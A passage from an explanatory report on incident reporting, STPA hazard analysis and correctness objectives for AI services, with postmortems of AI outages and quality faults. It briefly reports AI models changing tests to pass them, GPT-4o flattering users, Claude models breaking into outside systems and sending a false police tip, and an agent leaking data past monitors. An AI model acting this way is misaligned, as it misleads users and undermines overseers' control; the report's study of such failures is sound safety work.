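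Companies also choose what to publish. Tran and colleagues rejected three providers because most of their reports lacked enough detail about causes and remedies. They excluded AWS because it had published only 17 reports, although those were thorough. Many reports from the services they did use contained little more than a notice that the problem was over. The VOID contains few near misses, which are incidents that needed a response but did not affect customers. Companies may fail to notice these, or may fear that publishing them would look bad.

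Even a complete record of small incidents may reveal little about rare disasters. Cook warns that a change that removes frequent minor failures can introduce a rare and much larger one. BP's refinery in Texas City had a falling rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken the falling rate for evidence that its chemical processes were safe, although slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Small incidents are informative about large ones when both share a mechanism, as the two incidents with Google's servers did.

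### Aviation's investigators and the new AI reporting laws

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious aviation accidents independently of both the airlines and the aviation regulator, and publishes its findings. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The board still names a "probable cause", so independent investigation has not settled the dispute over root causes.

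Aviation also collects reports of near misses. According to Google, pilots and sailors in Britain can submit them confidentially to a program called CHIRP, which publishes analyses in newsletters. NASA has run a similar system for American aviation since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. This gives them the protection that Etsy promised its engineers, but it comes from a body outside their company.

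Governments have begun to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI models. Two of the three main duties were in force by early December 2026:

| Place | Duty begins | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2, 2025 | Without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
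| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

Under all three laws, the developer investigates first and decides whether the incident qualifies. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models, but none of the laws creates a body like the American safety board to investigate each serious accident and publish its findings. California keeps individual reports out of public records and plans to publish anonymous yearly summaries. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but other companies would learn much less from a short summary than from a full postmortem.

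The laws also concentrate on severe harm. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police hurt nobody, so it would probably not qualify. Other industries set the threshold much lower. When Paul O'Neill ran the aluminum company Alcoa, staff had to tell him within 24 hours about any injury that made an employee miss a day of work.

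## Analysing hazards when a loss must never happen

Engineers can learn from an incident report only after a failure has happened, which is too late if even one failure is unacceptable. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) acknowledge this limit of site reliability engineering, which Treynor Sloss founded. They write that error budgets suited web services that kept little lasting data, but some Google products now have "error budgets of zero" for events such as privacy breaches and data loss. They add that studying past failures doesn't necessarily help engineers anticipate new kinds of failure, and that Google works hard to prevent the failures it would learn from.

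Counting failures also can't show that a team has met a budget of zero, because a clean record, like a clean canary release, may only mean that a rare fault has not appeared yet. Google now uses a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, to look for such problems before they occur.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts of a system interact, which can happen even when every part works. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*, none of its components failed. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded,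 but the software's requirements did not mention this, and the software shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

More reliable parts would not have saved the lander. Leveson therefore separates reliability, where a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the people who live nearby.

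Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls, and feedback about what is actually happening. The controller can be a program, a person or a whole company. If a thermostat's sensor is beside an oven, the house stays cold even though the thermostat works perfectly, because the sensor measures the oven's heat. Site reliability engineers already use one such control loop. Nolan observes that a service level objective sets the goal and a service level indicator supplies the feedback.

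Falzone and Treynor Sloss also write that most accidents in complex systems involve parts that all work as designed. This claim is hard to check. Google's outage of June 2025 began with an ordinary bug, but STAMP can also describe it as poor control over the data that reached the servers. If STAMP can describe every accident, no accident can be evidence against it, so the case for using it depends on whether it helps engineers find problems they would otherwise miss.

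### The steps of STPA, applied to a quota tool

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for unsafe actions in advance. Google's published example is a tool that adjusts quotas, the limits on how much computing each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the tool lowers the quota to free the capacity.

Analysts first list the losses, which can be anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They then list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. For the quota tool, the loss is an outage of a critical service, and the hazard is that the service has a smaller quota than it needs. The safety constraint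 is the reverse of the hazard, so no quota may fall below what its service needs.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs control which others and what feedback each receives. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical diagram for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. In the quota tool's small part of the diagram, the tool sends new quotas to the quota system and gets back a figure for each service's usage.

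The analysts then ask how each action could be unsafe. STPA recognizes four ways. Falzone and Treynor Sloss discuss only the cut that goes too far, and the other entries here are illustrations:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for the quota tool |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | An unused quota stays high, and another service can't get the capacity it needs |
| It takes a wrong or inadequate action | It cuts a quota below what the service needs |
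| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It cuts a quota just before a predictable rise in traffic |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps lowering a quota after usage has begun to rise |

The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The tool's logic could be wrong, its usage figures could be wrong or missing, its command could get lost on the way to the quota system, or the quota system could mishandle the command. Google's engineers had concentrated on the logic and knew less about the usage figures, which came from several data collectors through a complicated calculation. If that calculation gave too low a number, the tool would follow its rules exactly and still give the service too little quota.

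### Weeks of warning that nobody received

This happened in 2021, when the tool received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's software delayed the quota cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same case, in which the delay was 30 days and no engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming cut.

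An availability target would have given no warning. Suppose the service needs 800 servers and has a quota of 1,000, but the quota tool reads its usage as 80 and schedules a cut to 100. For the 30 days before the cut, the service answers every request and uses none of its error budget. The quota tool shows no errors either, because it correctly processes the readings it receives. When the cut takes effect, the service is left with an eighth of the servers it needs. A burn-rate alert would page an engineer within about a minute, but only after the outage had begun.

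STPA directs attention to the hazardous state, which lasted for weeks. An alert for any pending quota below current usage would have given engineers 30 days to cancel the cut. The alert would have needed its own measurement of usage, because the tool's figure of 80 was below the quota of 100 and would not have triggered it.

Google had a very similar outage in December 2020, which may be the incident that Falzone and Treynor Sloss date to 2021. SecurityWeek quotes the company's explanation that parts of an old quota system reported zero usage for the User ID Service, which Google needs to log people in. After a grace period expired, automatic systems cut the service's quota. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), Google already had checks against many mistaken quota changes, but they did not cover a reported load of zero for a single service. An analyst examining the feedback would have had good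 reason to ask how the tool handles a report of zero usage.

### What the analyses cost and find

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes engineer-weeks and that Google's analyses have found hundreds of scenarios that its engineers could address before they caused outages. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a 2021 Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented" at least four major incidents. If the engineers worked half-time, the pilot took about 22 engineer-weeks, or five to six for each of the four incidents.

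Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* gives a smaller example. Klein, a Google Maps engineer, analyzed a planned program for adding road closures to the map. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. If an addition failed, the next comparison would find no difference between the lists, so the closure would never reach the map. Google Maps could then send drivers into a parade. Five engineers spent a total of 27 hours finding and correcting seven design flaws. The corrections took little time because nobody had built the program yet.

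These figures come from Google, which has published no comparison group. The hundreds of scenarios are only possible outages, and some might never have happened. Klein says colleagues had already approved the road-closure design, which suggests that ordinary review had missed the flaws, but another 27 hours of it might have found some of them. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and the evidence they cite includes presentations at MIT's own workshops.

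Google also rarely finishes an analysis. Klein says his colleagues usually stop about 20% of the way through, because they have already found so many problems. Snover, another Google engineer, contrasts this with MIT's approach, in which the designers of a nuclear plant are expected to solve every problem. Stopping early is a sensible use of engineers' time when the loss is a wrong turn, but it is hard to reconcile with a budget of zero, because the cause of a privacy breach may be in the 80% that nobody examined.

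STPA has spread slowly inside Google. Holthaus reports that most people who attended the company's three-day workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call STAMP the future of SRE, while Google's web page on the subject more cautiously describes the company as "exploring" it. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus were still introducing workshop participants to STPA with an exercise on software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

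### Leveson's case against Perrow and his critics

Leveson thinks that both Perrow and the researchers who studied high-reliability organizations confused reliability with safety. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow's definitions assume something has failed, while the high-reliability researchers assume that reliable people and parts will prevent accidents. The Mars lander contradicts both assumptions.

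Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's theory fits the record badly. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated lower, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to classifying whole industries, when two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Perrow conceded that some of the ratings might reflect how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

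A high death rate in mines does not contradict the theory, because Perrow was explaining one kind of accident and thought most disasters had ordinary causes. The objection to classifying whole industries is stronger than the comparison with mining. If the danger depends on the design, a safer design may be enough, which undermines Perrow's advice to abandon certain technologies.

Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of the high-reliability school. The organizations it studied understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, and safety was often their main purpose. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing because doing so is almost always safe with little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly towards another plane taking off from a crossing runway. Better judgment will not solve this problem, because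 the pilot can't see the whole system. Knight Capital's engineers couldn't see the whole system either when they removed the new trading code and made their losses worse.

Hochstein, who attended a workshop on STAMP, doubts in Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) that any group of engineers knows enough to draw all the control loops of a large internet service. Such a service changes every day, workers invent shortcuts that add loops the designers never knew about, and each recommended repair changes the system again. Hochstein expects Leveson to reply that a dangerous shortcut reveals a hazard the designers missed. That may be true, but it doesn't help designers who haven't seen the shortcut yet. Hochstein also asked the workshop's organizers for an example of an accident in a system designed with STPA. They knew of none, which worried Hochstein because a method's failures show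 where it is weak.

Dulac, Leveson and their colleagues concede that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but maintain that analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. Their concession brings them closer to Perrow than the tone of the dispute suggests. Analysis can make a catastrophe less likely, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

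### Applying STPA to AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. The control structure includes the agent, the programs that monitor it, the employees who check its work and the team that can shut it down. Mylius analysed one of 18 listed hazards, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company.

Several of the resulting scenarios concern people and ordinary software. The team might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. A program might order the agent's memory erased with no check that the erasure worked, which is another case of missing feedback. A company could fix both problems without understanding how the model works internally.

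The example comes from a published sketch of how a company might control such an agent, so it does not show how well STPA would work on a real one. Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops and forecasts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards, and recommended that companies without one start with a trial by one or two people. The same questions can be applied to the 2026 tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Starting a test is a control action by the company, and it is unsafe if the test computers have a live internet connection. The missing feedback is a check that the connection is closed.

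The model itself is much harder to analyze. Holthaus says STPA scenarios can lead engineers to the few hundred lines of code where a program makes an unsafe decision. A learned model has no such lines, because its behavior depends on billions of weights. Its actions are also hard to list. The quota tool changes one number, while an agent that can type commands has an almost unlimited choice of actions. The same action, such as deleting a file, may be its assigned task or a disaster. Analysts can group actions into categories such as "deletes data", but this doesn't help them predict when the model will delete data. They also can't confirm two of the four things a controller needs, its goal and its model of the world. A new version of the model may differ in both without any change to the diagram.

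Engineers can still constrain what surrounds the model. For example, they can enforce the rule "the agent must not delete live data" by denying the agent permission to delete it. This works when engineers can name the forbidden action in advance and block it without blocking useful work. It doesn't work when a model gives a patient the wrong drug dose, because right and wrong answers reach the patient in the same way, so a permission can't block only the wrong ones.

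## Setting service levels for the correctness of AI outputs

A server that sends a patient the wrong drug dose will normally record the request as a success, because it returned no error code. Suppose a model receives a million questions in a month, the server fails to answer 500 of them, and 10,000 of the answers are wrong. Availability is 99.95%, so a service with a 99.9% target still has half its error budget left, although only 98.95% of the questions were answered correctly.

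In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk about Bloomberg's AI platform, Griffith and Furino (2025) give an example service level objective that at least 99.9% of calls to a language model return something other than a server error. They name correctness as a key issue, but their worked objectives cover only errors and speed. Munaf (2026), in *Observability for LLMs*, describes a fault that such objectives would miss. When the machines that serve a model run short of memory, fewer reference documents fit into each request and more answers break off early, so complaints rise while the error rate stays normal.

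Todd Underwood, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, argues in Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that the quality of a model's output is the only service level objective a team running AI systems can have. If a payment company's model labels every transaction as fraudulent, the company takes no payments, even if the model responds quickly.

### Why nobody may know the right answer

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that correctness is often the easiest kind of quality to measure when reference answers or verifiable facts exist. For ordinary data processing, Google suggests using hand-checked records or recalculating a sample of outputs by an independent method, which can be too slow or expensive for everyday use.

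The answer to a request like "help me reply to my landlord" can't be checked by recalculating it. Competent people would write different letters, and an accurate letter can still be bad advice. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) argues that language models can reach a measurable average quality on well-defined tasks, but can't keep every error within a fixed bound, because open-ended work has no fixed criterion of correctness.

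Even when a right answer exists, engineers may not learn it until much later. A bank may learn that its model missed a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge weeks later. If disputes take 30 days to arrive, a new fault can use up a four-week error budget before the first confirmed error appears. Many users never report what happened after they followed a model's advice. In a talk summarized by MLOps Community, Underwood says of model training that quality is the only true end-to-end measure but usually comes too late, so engineers also need faster substitutes.

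### Six indicators and their blind spots

Each of the usual indicators measures something slightly different from correctness:

| Indicator | What it misses | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Anything users ask that the test leaves out | Train the model on the test questions |
| People grading a random sample | Rare errors, and errors the graders don't recognize | Choose lenient graders |
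| Another model as grader | Errors the grader would also make | Write in the style the grader prefers |
| User corrections | Mistakes users don't notice | Make the model more agreeable, or complaints harder to send |
| Task completion | Harm done along the way | Count an abandoned conversation as a solved problem |
| Checks by code | Whatever the check doesn't test | Change the check |

Fixed tests are cheap and repeatable, but they become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says its recent models scored almost perfectly on an older test for disallowed content, so OpenAI added a harder one resembling real conversations. The harder test concentrates on cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic. A service level objective needs the error rate that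 users encounter, which an easy test can understate and a deliberately hard one overstates.

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of short factual questions. One got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. An accuracy objective would favor the first model, even though it made almost three times as many errors. A model could meet an objective that limits only wrong answers by refusing every question, so a team also needs a separate limit on refusals.

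Sampling real conversations avoids unrepresentative questions, but people have to read them, which is slow and raises privacy concerns. Providers therefore use models as graders. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a grading model web access and asked it to find factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT questions. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, so human grades aren't a perfect standard either.

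A grader can do much worse on specialized work. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 a hundred times on engineering requirements from a NASA challenge. In the median run, the model caught 33% of the real problems, and the median false alarm rate was 11%. Graders can also misapply a policy. OpenAI traced one low score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate hateful text, though its policies allow such translation.

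User corrections take almost no effort to collect, but they leave out every mistake that users miss. Automated checks work well when a program can test the result, for example by running code the model wrote. Underwood warns that an AI system told to make its code pass a test will often change the test. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the test where the model cannot edit it, although the model may still write code that passes the test and fails elsewhere.

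### Separate budgets for clumsy and dangerous answers

Like an ordinary error budget, a single error rate for answers counts every failure the same, whether long-winded or fatal. Suppose an assistant for a chain of pharmacies answers a million questions a month, and its owner sets three objectives:

| Severity | Example | Allowed per month | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | A correct answer buried in irrelevant detail | 50,000 (5%) | Improve the next version |
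| Wrong | The wrong closing time for a branch | 10,000 (1%) | Stop launches if exceeded |
| Dangerous | A tenfold overdose | None | Investigate every case, and switch off dose advice if necessary |

If all three kinds of error shared a budget of 60,000, a month with 20,000 clumsy answers, 5,000 wrong ones and 100 overdoses would use only 42% of it. Separate budgets make the overdoses visible, but they also tempt a team close to its limit to reclassify wrong answers as clumsy. Written definitions with examples help prevent this, as does having someone outside the team regrade some of the answers.

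OpenAI separates major from minor factual errors in a similar way. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major error in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. In the newer model's responses, 4.5% of individual claims were wrong to some degree. Each response had 7.2 correct claims on average, so there was about one incorrect claim for every three responses. A provider could describe the same model as 95.5% correct or as making a mistake in up to a third of its responses, so it has to specify what its objective measures.

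### Correcting for the grader's own mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong, and a grading model catches 90% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct answers. It flags 0.9% of all answers rightly and 1.98% wrongly, or 2.88% in total. The share of answers flagged is almost three times the true error rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians published in 1978. People first grade some answers by hand to measure how often the grader catches errors and how often it raises false alarms. The true error rate is then:

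(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals built from raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction still works if the model being graded gets better or worse, but it assumes that the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. If they drift and engineers keep using the old values, the estimate can be badly wrong:

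| What has changed | True error rate | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 2.88% | 1.0% |
| False alarms rise from 2% to 3% | 1% | 3.87% | 2.1% |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 1% | 1% | 1.89% | −0.1% |
| Errors double, but the grader catches only 45% | 2% | 2.86% | 1.0% |

The negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong. The doubled error rate is more worrying because the estimate hardly moves. This could happen if a new model made more convincing mistakes, or the same mistakes as its grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself.

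Engineers can watch for drift in the grader by giving it the same 2,000 correct, hand-checked answers every week. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it should flag about 40, give or take about six. If the rate rises to 3%, it will flag about 60. This test reveals changes in the grader but not in the kind of mistakes it has to catch, so people also need to check new answers from each version of the model. Munaf also recommends watching faster signals, such as searches that return no documents and answers that stop at the length limit. These can warn of trouble within minutes, but Munaf gives no figures for how well they predict wrong answers.

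When errors are rare, a model grader may not save human work. To estimate the 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points using this grader, people would have to check about 25,000 randomly chosen answers to measure the grader's own accuracy well enough. They could get the same precision without the grader by checking about 9,500 answers. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For a given number of human labels, none beat human grading alone, although a grader did on an easier benchmark.

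A grader is fast, and if it stays stable, engineers can measure its accuracy once and then use the grader every day for months. It also narrows the search for errors. In 100,000 answers it would flag 2,880, of which 900 would be real errors, whereas people reading 2,880 randomly chosen answers would find about 29.

### How many clean answers show that a failure is rare

A tenfold overdose should be far rarer than 1%, so a team has to check many more answers to show that the rate is low enough. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is 0.9999^n, as with a rare fault in a canary release. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 answers, so a team that finds no dangerous answers in 30,000 can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of answers required is roughly three divided by the rate, so a limit of 1 in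 a million requires about 3 million.

A sample with no dangerous answers only sets an upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers, as *SignalCount* (2026) explains for database searches that find no matches. A service that answers 10 million questions a day could have no dangerous answers in a sample of 30,000 and still give almost 1,000 a day. Even at a rate of 1 in a million, it would give ten a day.

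An imperfect grader adds still more work. If it catches 90% of dangerous answers, the team needs 3.3 million answers instead of 3 million. If it also flags 2% of safe answers, people have to check about 67,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, those checks would take 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. The team would have to repeat much of this work for each new version of the model.

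Researchers can also misread a result that shows no failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models behave when their tools occasionally fail. At the three lowest failure rates, its first analysis found no failures in any of 90 groups of trials, because 50 trials per group were too few.

The calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble the sample. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that the rate of policy violations depends on what fraction of users are trying to cause them, and that fraction can rise after launch. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

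Researchers are looking for ways to estimate very small failure rates with fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the test questions most likely to produce a failure to forecast failures across the much larger number of questions a model will receive in use. The method assumes that past questions are representative of future ones.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate by altering a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered copy fails once in ten answers, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of those failures, the original fails about once in a million answers. The method worked for events as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient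 as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

Those tests used two small models and events that a program could recognize, such as the appearance of particular words. Dangerous medical advice is harder for a program to recognize. The method also estimates the risk for one fixed question at a time, and its estimate can be too low if the altered copy rarely fails in some of the ways the original can.

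For rare, severe harms, a provider usually can't show by sampling that it has met its objective. It can still treat every known case as a breach, and it can reduce its reliance on the model. For example, a pharmacy could let the assistant explain a prescription but have ordinary software check every dose against a fixed maximum. That would stop a tenfold overdose that exceeded the maximum, but not a wrong dose within the permitted range.

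### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

The calculations so far treat errors as independent. If 1,000 customers each ask a different pharmacist the same question, and each pharmacist has an independent 1% chance of error, about ten customers get bad advice, and a second opinion will usually correct it. If all 1,000 customers ask one version of a model, it may get the question right for everyone or wrong for nearly everyone. The average error rate across many questions could still be 1%, but each error can affect many people at once, and asking again may not help. One correction can also fix the answer for every later user.

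Correlation also weakens the evidence from a sample with no errors. Suppose the 30,000 graded answers cover only 3,000 different questions, each asked ten times, and the model always answers a given question the same way. The sample then contains 3,000 independent results, which is enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of a model's copies were by having the copies bet on which of two answers was correct. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. N such copies are worth N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. Together, the ten copies scored 67.6%, no better than the 70.2% of one copy alone, and using 40 copies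 did not help.

Training on human preferences was part of the cause, because it pushes a model towards a narrower range of answers. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80. Errors from different models were less similar, with a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. These were fairly small open models answering questions about common misconceptions, and the results may differ for larger models on other tasks.

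Stronger models also share mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the questions may have leaked into the training data.

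*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on what one counts as independence, because even unrelated models would get some hard questions wrong. That matters for deciding whether AI companies have made their models too similar, but much less for a provider that uses one model to check another. The provider needs to know how often both models will be wrong on the same question, whatever the reason.

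Suppose a model gets 1% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and a second model checks its answers. If their errors were independent and the second model also had an error rate of 1%, they would agree on the same wrong answer about once in 30,000 questions. Suppose instead that the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on a wrong answer about once in 330 questions, 90 times as often.

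### Narrow tasks and general assistants

Correctness objectives work best where the task is narrow and someone can check the result. For extracting details from documents, tianpan.co's *What 99.9% Uptime Means When Your Model Is Occasionally Wrong* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, proposes checking a sample of the fields against known values. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices. An employee checks 1,000 at random and finds that 970 have the correct total. The estimated accuracy is 97%, give or take about one percentage point, which supports an objective of 95%. Code can also check that the items add up to the total. Suppliers will complain if the company underpays them, but they may not report overpayments.

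A general assistant has no such fixed task. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of its traffic, and the error rate on them rises from 1% to 10% while the rate on all other questions stays at 1%. The overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.18%, and a measurement accurate to 0.2 points could easily miss that change.

The provider can set separate objectives for fields such as medicine, law and programming. But clinicians would still have to check about 9,500 answers to estimate the medical error rate to within 0.2 percentage points, and users keep finding new uses that fit none of the categories. Critics are right that a single figure for a general assistant falsely reassures customers who read it as a promise about their own questions.

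The figure can still be useful to the provider, because even a rough measure can detect large changes. Without any measure of quality, a team will fall back on error codes and response times, which is Underwood's complaint. The measured share of responses with major factual errors fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for GPT-5. That fall is probably real even if the grader made many mistakes, although a grader that tended to miss the kinds of errors GPT-5 makes would exaggerate it.

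An overall objective is therefore reasonable as an alarm and as a reason to stop a release when quality falls, but meeting it is weak evidence that a release is safe. A hospital that wants to know whether an assistant gives correct doses would learn more by testing it on several thousand of the hospital's own questions and having its own pharmacists grade the answers.

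## Diagnosing failures in deployed AI services

AI providers have released models and settings that made answers worse while error rates stayed normal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated reports on several of these faults and on ordinary outages, so readers can compare how quickly engineers found and fixed each kind.

### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed at the same time. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new program that collected monitoring data from thousands of computers. The program made each computer send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, the software that manages the computers, and these queries overloaded it. OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster without trouble, because the overload appeared only in larger clusters.

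The programs that answered users could run without the control plane, but needed it to look up one another's addresses. Saved addresses kept them working for up to 20 minutes while the faulty program continued to spread. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before customers saw errors, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16. But they had to remove the program through the control plane, which was too overloaded to give them access. They shrank clusters, blocked queries and added capacity until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

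OpenAI describes several systems failing at once and "interacting in unexpected ways", which is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. But an ordinary precaution would probably have prevented the failure. If engineers had first installed the program on one large cluster and waited for the saved addresses to expire, they would have seen the problem there.

### A model that users liked too much

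In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed the usual tests and a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision.

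The update's training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the trial judged the model by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in such a trial, and a larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

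xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X, changed more abruptly that July and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought back a set of outdated instructions, much as Knight Capital's update revived an abandoned function. Elon Musk had first blamed the bot for being too compliant with users. xAI paused Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, then removed the old instructions.

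### Three bugs at once

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's first long report on quality faults, covers August and September 2025. It describes a routing error that began on August 5 and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

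On August 25, 2025, a faulty setting made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious errors into code. Another bug appeared at about the same time in the program that chooses each next word, using probabilities the model calculates for every candidate. Chips working at different levels of precision had sometimes produced different results for the most likely word, which was then dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. When its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which occasionally returned completely wrong results. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

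Anthropic had released these changes to small canary groups first, but its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that such complaints are often unfounded. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, its engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine traffic change.

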